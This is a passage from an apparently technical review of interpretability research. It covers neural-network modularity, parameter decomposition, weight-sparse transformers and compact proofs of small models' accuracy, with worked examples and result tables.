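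Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that grouping neurons is the wrong approach, because a neuron may do little more than carry signals for several computations. They instead choose a sub-task and search for the weights that perform it. They freeze the trained network and train a mask to delete as many weights as possible while preserving performance on the sub-task.

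Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers and give the last two digits of each sum. The networks could have used the same weights for both sums, but they learned addition twice, in different weights. When the researchers deleted the weights one network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the accuracies after the same deletion were 2% and 100%.

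Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks specialise but don't reuse their parts. Software is easy to check because its parts are both specialised and reused. A programmer would write one addition routine and prove it correct once, whereas a proof about these networks would have to cover each copy of the routine.

A mask that preserves a skill shows that the selected weights can perform it, but the full network may perform it differently. Training a mask is itself a form of training, and Golechha and colleagues mention work that found subnetworks able to perform tasks inside networks with random weights. The deletion test is better evidence, because it shows whether the full network fails without the selected weights.

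### The choice of basis

The methods so far treat neurons, or the weights between them, as the natural units, but a layer's activations can also be measured along other directions. A basis is a set of directions that is enough to describe every possible activation, and the usual one has one direction per neuron.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and passes each to its own neuron. The layer then has two unconnected halves and an n-cut of 0. If one neuron instead outputs $a+b$ and the other $a-b$, all four links have strength 1, and the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1, no better than chance. The layer still preserves both numbers, since half the sum of the two outputs is $a$ and half their difference is $b$.

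The choice of basis also changes what happens when we remove something. If $a=3$ and $b=1$, the neurons output 4 and 2. Switching off the first neuron gives 0 and 2, so we would read $a=1$ and $b=-1$, both wrong. If we instead remove the direction that carries $a$, the outputs become 1 and −1, and $b$ still reads 1. Testing therefore finds two perfect modules in the rotated basis but none among the neurons.

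Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of hidden separation in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They compared two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They searched the activations for a part that served each task, then removed each part in turn. Their score is high when removing either part harms its own task but not the other.

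| Units allowed | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a more general linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the tanh networks' score only to 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from studying single neurons that such networks weren't modular.

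A more flexible search has more chances to find a separation by accident, but Saha and colleagues guard against this by testing on new data. They also report that vision models separate content from style, and language models separate grammar from meaning. The test they describe for these models is weaker, checking, for instance, whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence share its content in one set of directions and its style in the other. Passing this test shows that the information is separable, but doesn't guarantee that the model processes it separately.

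Rotated modules also help a solver less than modules made of neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron individually, so if the neurons receive $a+b$ and $a-b$, whether each is active depends on both $a$ and $b$. The solver then can't check the two modules separately, so it loses the large reduction in work that independent modules allow. A rotated module may still be useful to someone who wants to monitor or remove a function.

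### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids choosing a basis for the activations in advance. It writes the network's weights as a sum of pieces, each meant to carry out one small part of the computation. The layer that outputs $a+b$ and $a-b$ has a simple decomposition:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

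The first piece reads $a$ and writes to both neurons, and the second does the same for $b$. Each is a rank-one matrix, so it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. If most inputs contain only $a$ or only $b$, this split needs only one piece for each of those inputs, while splitting the matrix by rows, with one piece for each neuron, needs both. Preferring fewer pieces therefore selects the more informative split.

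Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four conditions for the pieces, which they call parameter components:

- They add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

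The third condition prevents someone from cheating by inventing a separate component for every training example, each built to give the right output for that example alone. The result would be a lookup table that had nothing to do with how the network works. It would pass a test that removed all the other components at once, but it would fail if only some were removed, because the rest would interfere.

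There are far too many combinations to check them all. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, check a random selection during training:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, possibly more than it has rows or columns, so that the method can handle superposition.
2. Train small helper networks to predict how much each subcomponent matters on a given input, as a number $g$ from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (essential).
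3. Multiply each subcomponent by $g+(1-g)r$, where $r$ is a random number from 0 to 1. An essential subcomponent keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can end up with any strength.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the helper networks so that the output stays close to the original, with a penalty for every $g$ above 0.

They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. One of them stored five features in two dimensions. Given 20 subcomponents, the method used five, each matching one feature, and shrank the rest to almost zero. Another network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 simple functions. The method found 100 subcomponents in that network's first weight matrix, one for each function, even though every function was spread over many neurons.

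The 2026 method replaces some of the random choices with an adversarial search for the combination of removals that changes the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active subcomponents. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so treating each head as a unit would have split them up.

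The decomposition is only partly faithful. When supposedly unneeded subcomponents were removed at random, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When all of them were removed, it did about as well as the original had after 12%. The results were worse when removals were chosen adversarially. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal.

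Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable. An adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from thousands of inactive subcomponents, and ruling this out might exclude descriptions that are accurate in practice. Their position is reasonable for someone trying to understand or edit a model, but a proof would need a bound on such interference.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and they changed its output so that the model would favour the letter "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects. They say they picked a favourable example, so the experiment is a proof of concept.

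### How short the description is

The preference for few, simple components is related to the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the explanation and the details needed to apply it to each case.

For the 67-million-parameter model, a count of the information needed at one position has to include both which subcomponents are used and the numbers they contain. Identifying the 205 subcomponents needed, out of roughly 10,000, takes about 1,400 bits, compared with about 10,000 bits for a separate yes or no for each. Those 205 subcomponents contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, 1% to 3% as many as the 28 million weights in the matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

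But the full dictionary of active subcomponents contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, so it may be no shorter than the weights it replaces. A proof about a narrow set of inputs might need only a small part of the dictionary, but a proof about every input would need all of it and would also have to show that the right subcomponents are active for each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a computation involving only a short list of weights can still require a long description, because even a few subcomponents can interact in complicated ways through nonlinear functions. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. They also say the field has no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, so their penalties are stand-ins for one.

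### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a short description that fits perfectly may not be the only one. Consider XOR, the function that returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A small network can compute it with two neurons:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

A network output above 0.5 counts as 1. The second neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "a and b". The first neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as "true", it computes "a or b", and the network's answer is "a or b, but not both". If we count only 1 as "true", the first neuron already computes XOR, and the second neuron's cancelling of the output when both inputs are 1 is redundant. Both accounts match the network on all four possible inputs.

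An intervention can distinguish the "or" account from the XOR account. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 0 but set $h_1$ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output is 2, which counts as 1. The "or" account predicts this, while the XOR account predicts 0. Interventions can therefore rule out an explanation that fits every ordinary input.

Such tests can leave more than one explanation, though. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. For one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found many different circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a given circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms, using interventions like the one above. Both matched the network perfectly,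 each in more than one place.

These networks are tiny, and a function with four possible inputs gives few opportunities to tell explanations apart. A richer task would rule out more candidate explanations, but a larger network also has vastly more of them, too many to list. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Researchers who want a unique explanation would need stricter criteria, such as the requirement in parameter decomposition that any combination of unneeded components be removable.

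One valid decomposition is enough for a proof, even if others exist. Alternative decompositions are a greater problem for claims about what a network lacks, or about what will happen when someone changes it. If an auditor finds and disables a circuit that can produce a harmful behaviour by itself, the behaviour may continue because another circuit can also produce it. The auditor would have to test the whole network again after the change.

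## Networks trained to be modular or sparse

Developers can train a network to be far more clustered than usual or to have very few connections. Both changes can make circuits smaller, and in some small agents each cluster had a clear function. But researchers have so far tested these clusters and circuits without proving anything about them. The method that produces the clearest circuits also takes at least a hundred times more computation than ordinary training.

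### Rewarding a network for clusters

Developers can train a network to form clusters by adding a penalty for badly separated ones to the quantity that training reduces. Filan and colleagues based such a penalty on the eigenvalues used in spectral clustering, and it made plain networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. In 2023 Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) describes the method's aim as making diagrams of networks easier to read.

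Networks may not become modular without some pressure to do so during training. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained without noise, or with noise of a constant size, developed non-modular solutions even to modular tasks.

Golechha and colleagues reward clusterability directly. Their measure $C$, the share of squared weight that stays within clusters, is easy to compute during training, so they subtract it from the quantity that training reduces:

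$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}-\lambda C$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets how much clusterability counts. The method divides each layer into equal blocks in advance, without first looking for natural clusters, and training then concentrates the weight inside those blocks.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with weights of 3 inside the blocks and 1 between them. Then $C$ is 18/20, or 0.9. Halving the crossing weights raises $C$ to about 0.97. If $\lambda$ is 40, a value Golechha and colleagues used, this lowers the loss by 2.9. An image classifier that guesses among ten classes has a prediction error of 2.3, so the incentive to shrink the crossing weights is strong.

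They tried the method on small image classifiers, a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, and several language models. The addition model solved its task completely even with every component fully clustered. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Pythia-70m. The last column is an estimate of how much ordinary link strength still crosses between clusters, assuming that all crossing weights are one size and all internal weights are another.

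| Clusters | C before | C after | Link strength still crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 39% |

The estimates are high because squaring makes small weights count little. With eight clusters, the crossing weights would be 9% as large as the internal ones, but there are seven times as many of them. The method also did not apply to the language models' attention layers, so information could still pass between clusters there.

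### Smaller circuits without clearer jobs

Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size by repeatedly deleting, for each label, connections that didn't contribute to recognising it. In a classifier of small photographs, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the clustered network's. The researchers report that clustering didn't reduce overall performance, although Gemma, a small Google language model they fine-tuned on chemistry questions, did worse with clusters.

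Golechha and colleagues have changed their account of what the clusters do. The first version, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that clusters learned disjoint circuits for different labels. A 2025 version, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, gave examples. One cluster could recognise trucks with all the others switched off, and accuracy on trucks collapsed without it. But they ran this test only on the clustered network, so it couldn't show that clustering had caused the specialisation. The latest version, more neutrally titled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that clustered models form smaller circuits but do not specialise more by task.

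Their test of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, helps to explain how both can be true. They divided its layers into four clusters, took predictions that the full model got right, and tested them with only one cluster left on at a time. In the ordinary model, about 30% of these predictions failed with every cluster, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. For many predictions, any of three clusters was enough, which means that clusters can work separately without specialising in different jobs.

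This difference affects how easily a solver can check the clusters separately. If a requirement concerned only trucks and a single cluster recognised them, the solver could concentrate on that cluster and use simple bounds to show that the others don't interfere. If all four clusters contribute to the truck score, the solver has to add up a bound for each, and the total may be too loose to prove the requirement because the clusters share an input.

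Smaller circuits could still reduce the search, because fewer neurons matter to each label. But Golechha and colleagues found the circuits by pruning on examples, and the connections they deleted might matter on other inputs. Their experiments show that developers can build structure into a network. They also partly tested whether that structure matches what the network does, and the results were disappointing.

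### Navigation modules

Soligo and colleagues found modules with clearer functions in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour instead of supplying correct answers. The agents move around small grids one step at a time. In one task, an agent must reach the correct one of two keys. In the others, it must reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, either on a 4 × 4 grid or in a small three-dimensional space. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons receives the positions of the objects relative to the agent and chooses each move.

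They adapted brain-inspired modular training and used this penalty:

$$L_{cc}=\lambda_{cc}\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

The sum covers every connection in the network, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two neurons, and $d_s$ adjusts how much distance counts relative to the size of the weight. The logarithm makes the penalty lower for a few large weights than for many small ones. If distance is ignored, two weights of 1 together add 1.39 to the penalty, while a single weight of 2 adds 1.10. The program also occasionally swaps the positions of strongly connected neurons if this lowers the penalty. After the main training, Soligo and colleagues pruned the weakest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

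To detect modules, the researchers started with the Louvain algorithm, a standard network science method that looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. Used alone, it tended to split modules between layers, so they merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved a combined score. One part of the score was isolation, the share of a group's link strength that stays inside it. The other was agreement with a second grouping, based on which neurons' activations rise and fall together.

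Soligo and colleagues found modules that each controlled movement along one axis. They tested this by replacing all of a module's parameters with −50, which effectively disables it. Disabling a module cut up/down moves by 95% in one network for the key task, and forward/backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional network. A less strongly penalised network was less cleanly divided: disabling one module cut up/down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left/right moves by only 42%. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module made agents succeed less often but didn't increase the share of moves that ended in failure. The changes in behaviour matched the modules' proposed roles, which is good evidence of faithfulness.

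At the penalty where modules first appeared, average returns fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer on average, though the final networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters.

Soligo and colleagues suggest that solvers could verify such modules in isolation, but they didn't try it. The obstacle tasks show why this might be difficult. An obstacle is directly to the agent's left only if it is one column away and in the same row. A left/right module that receives only column positions can't distinguish this obstacle from one in another row, so it can't avoid collisions without also ruling out many safe moves. This may be why the networks responded less to obstacles as their modules became fully independent. In the key task, both modules still used the target key's identity at every penalty strength, so contracts for them would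 have to account for this shared input.

These agents are also too small to show that modules save work. The 4 × 4 grid has at most about a million arrangements of an agent, a goal and three obstacles, so a computer could run the network on all of them.

In another experiment, sparse networks were useful even without a proof. An agent trained to play the video game Pong learned a single module with strong connections to the input giving the opponent's position. These connections made the agent vulnerable if the opponent changed strategy. When Soligo and colleagues retrained it without this input, its performance dropped only slightly.

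### Forcing weights to zero

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI imposed structure on language models without choosing any clusters. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. Their method has two stages, training and pruning:

1. After each training step, keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero.
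2. Start with all the weights and gradually keep fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives.
3. Choose a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string.
4. Train a mask that deletes as many nodes as possible while the model still does the task. A node is a neuron or a similarly small component, and deleting it means freezing it at its average activation.
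5. Count the remaining connections, and average the counts over 20 tasks.

The pruned model must reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary one, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues deleted the circuits and left everything else in place, the model did much worse on the tasks.

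Keeping fewer weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then predicts a double mark if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

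Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, then compares the average with a threshold. If this description is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting extra open brackets in a comment before a flat list.

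Predicting a new error is stronger evidence for a circuit than matching the examples used to find it. But a mechanism can be understandable and still give wrong answers. This model would fail a specification requiring correct brackets in every list, and the circuit shows where to look for counterexamples.

### Whether the small circuits are real

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other texts rather than with its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder to pass.

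Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about ten nodes. Even so, pruning seems able to build a skill out of parts that the model doesn't use that way.

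A further test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name or the one opposite to the gender of the second. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. In those cases the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have matched the first name, but pruning often found a circuit that got them wrong.

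Drori's circuits may be less faithful than OpenAI's because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Still, a proof about one of the misleading circuits would not establish anything about the model.

### Interpreting single weights

One test that doesn't depend on pruning is to examine what individual weights do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

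To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If $CE_0$ is the original model's error, $CE_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $CE_f$ the error with the weight restored only where rule $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{CE_f-CE_0}{CE_\varnothing-CE_0}.$$

Suppose removing the weight raises the error from 2.3000 to 2.3010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.3001. Restoring the weight there recovers 90% of the effect. For a good rule, this figure must be at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of the text, which excludes rules like "always".

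| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one had about six times as many reliably interpretable weights. The absolute rates are less certain. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved them by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

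In the OpenAI model, one neuron that responds to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, and the method found a separate rule for each, several of which concerned the number of digits. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested the rules only on text like the training data, so the rules can't serve as contracts in a proof. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

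### Sparse networks that don't separate

A sparse network doesn't necessarily divide into separate parts. Suppose each layer has 1,024 neurons, and each neuron receives only two links from the layer before, so that 0.2% of the possible weights are nonzero. If the links are arranged in a pattern called a butterfly, ten such layers are enough for every output to depend on every input. By contrast, two blocks of 512 neurons with no links between them are separate, even if half of the possible weights are nonzero.

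The OpenAI circuits are small but not isolated. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. A proof covering all possible text would have to bound whatever arrives through the unused connections.

Exact zeros have an advantage over the small weights that a clusterability loss leaves behind. A zero weight transmits nothing on any input, so a proof can ignore it. Leo Gao similarly argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main appeal of forcing weights to zero is being certain that no interference remains between parts that should not interact.

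Sparsity can also encourage modules, but it does not guarantee them. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found that penalties favouring sparse weights produced compact subnetworks for particular tasks, mostly in the deeper layers, while the earlier layers remained shared. A contract for one of these subnetworks would still depend on the shared layers.

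Groups of neurons may specialise and still depend on one another. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons competed to process each input. The groups specialised whether or not training used only a few of them at a time, but only those trained a few at a time could work alone.

### The price of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. This is partly because GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros break up. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its specialised matrix circuits, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that handle irregular work. Better software could recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are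 unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They also found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described this as a challenge.

Training networks to be modular or sparse may not always be worth the drawbacks. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Researchers may therefore be able to trace some circuits without special training, though a proof would still have to cover the many small weights.

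In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI proposes either making sparse training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues took a first step towards extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

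If bridges work on larger models, developers could study an efficient dense model through a sparse copy, perhaps only for a narrow set of important behaviours. But a proof about the copy would apply to the dense model only if developers could bound how much the two differ, and the bridges have been trained to make them agree on average, not on every input.

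## Proofs about small models shortened by understanding them

Researchers who understand how a small network works can sometimes prove how accurate it is with far less computation than running it on every input. Proofs that take less computation usually give weaker guarantees. The main obstacle is leftover error with no known pattern, because researchers have to assume that such errors combine in the worst possible way. For whole language models, such proofs still guarantee nothing useful.

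### Cost and tightness

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee about it. A compact proof is a proof about a model's performance that takes less computation than running every input. It establishes a number $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(l,M(t))\right]\ge b.$$

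Here $M(t)$ is the model's output on input $t$, $l$ is the right answer, and $f$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The left side is the model's average accuracy over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $b$ is a lower bound on that accuracy.

The proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of a model of that type, whatever its weights. The second is a record of that calculation for one set of weights. The second part is much longer, so the number of arithmetic operations in it is a fair measure of the proof's length.

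Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but takes the most computation. If the model takes four numbers from 0 to 63, this means 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 runs. The interesting proofs lie between this and the trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation.

A guarantee of at least 95% accuracy is weaker than the specifications that solvers check, since it allows about 839,000 failures among those inputs. But the proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each. Gross and colleagues point out that the proofs therefore also give a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs, including one that an adversary chooses.

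### A model that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers. Each had one attention layer with a single head and no other layers of neurons. On average they were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

The answer appears at the last position, and three calculations contribute to it. The first gives each of the four numbers an attention score, which determines its weight in an average. The second turns this weighted average into a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The third, the direct path, carries the last number to the output without using attention.

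The models find the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4, whatever the last number is. For the input 10, 3, 15, 12, about 97% of the weight falls on 15. If the 12 were a 14, about 77% would, so inputs with two large numbers close in value are difficult. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter.

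### Removing cases

Each of these facts lets a proof skip some work. The first saving comes from the weighted average. A mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it replaced the others. So if the model is right on inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, it must also be right on 5, 9, 40, 12. The proof needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the least favourable order for each. There are at most 64<sup>3</sup> = 262,144 such combinations, each with a few possible numbers of copies of the other number.

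The second saving uses the rule that larger numbers get more attention. Any number well below the largest gets little weight, so the proof can treat all such numbers together and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. The required gap varies from case to case, and the proof takes it from a table prepared in advance. The proof counts inputs with numbers inside the gap as failures. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, these were about 6.9% of inputs.

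Approximating the attention scores shortens the proof further. The scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the model might attend to. Almost all of this table is one simple pattern, in which scores increase from column to column and are the same in every row. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. The proof can calculate it exactly and put a limit on the rest.

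Gross and colleagues combined such steps into 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
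| The same, with the cheapest limit on the error | 2 million | 31.6% |

The drop from 141 trillion operations to 34 million overstates the value of understanding the model, because part of it comes from multiplying the weight matrices together once and reusing the results. A more careful run through every input could do the same. The approximations in the last two rows save little computation on a model this small because every proof still has to multiply out the matrices for the copying step. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for that step, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the model copies so efficiently.

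The advantage is much clearer for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, there are about 10<sup>36</sup> possible inputs, and running them all would take about 10<sup>21</sup> times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof that checks combinations of three numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

These figures cover checking a proof but not finding it. People had to study the models and write the general theorems by hand. The simplest way to prepare the table of gaps takes longer than running the model on every input, although Gross and colleagues expect it would be easy to speed up.

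### Why small errors add up

Some looseness in a bound can be avoided. Suppose that one part of a model contributes 5 or −5 to a score, depending on the last number, and another part contributes the opposite, each give or take 0.1. The total is never below −0.2, but adding the separate minimums of −5.1 gives a bound of −10.2. Simple contracts between components that share an input have this weakness. Moving the term that depends on the last number from one part to the other before taking the minimums fixes it. Gross and colleagues did this with averages, which raised the accuracy proved in the third row of the table from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

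That works because the two parts cancel in a known way. Leftover errors often have no such pattern. In these models the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and each entry is the sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Suppose that, once the simple patterns are removed, every number left in the four matrices is either 0.1 or −0.1. Each term is then 0.0001 or −0.0001. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.02 in size. But a proof that uses only the sizes of the numbers has to allow for every term having the same sign, which gives a total of about 3.3, roughly 180 times larger. Multiplying the matrices out would give the real total, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation.

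Gross and colleagues used several methods to bound how much the leftovers could change the difference between two attention scores in one of their models. The next table shows these upper bounds. Raising an input number by one changes its score by about 6.9 on the same scale, so dividing a bound by 6.9 gives roughly how far apart two numbers must be before the proof can show that the larger gets more attention.

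| How the proof limits the leftovers | Largest possible change | Numbers must differ by about |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out only some of them | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Keep all four separate | 97 | 14 |
| Use only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 396 |

The input numbers only go up to 63, so the last method proves nothing about attention. In this model, moving from the second method to the third lowered the proven accuracy from 64% to 29%.

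The model has only one layer. In a deeper network, leftover errors from each layer also pass through the next, where the error recursion described earlier can enlarge them. Gross and colleagues call this accumulation the main challenge for compact proofs. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up, in which case better understanding wouldn't help. One could instead give up worst-case certainty and estimate how the errors typically behave.

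### Addition as numerical integration

The largest-number models had no layers of ReLU neurons, which make up much of a normal transformer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed such a layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their models add two numbers modulo 59, returning the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, and the models get all of them right.

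Earlier researchers had worked out most of the method. The model places each number $a$ at an angle $ka$ on a circle, for a few values of $k$ called frequencies. It averages the points for $a$ and $b$, which gives a point at the halfway angle, $k(a+b)/2$. A layer of 512 neurons then doubles this angle, and the model chooses the answer $c$ whose angle matches best. But the earlier researchers had confirmed this doubling only by running every input, and had not explained how the layer does it.

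Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. The neurons in their main model therefore form four groups, each with its own job, and the model adds up their results. Within a group, each neuron has an input angle $\phi$ and an output angle almost exactly twice as large, and the input angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons the result would be exact:

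$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

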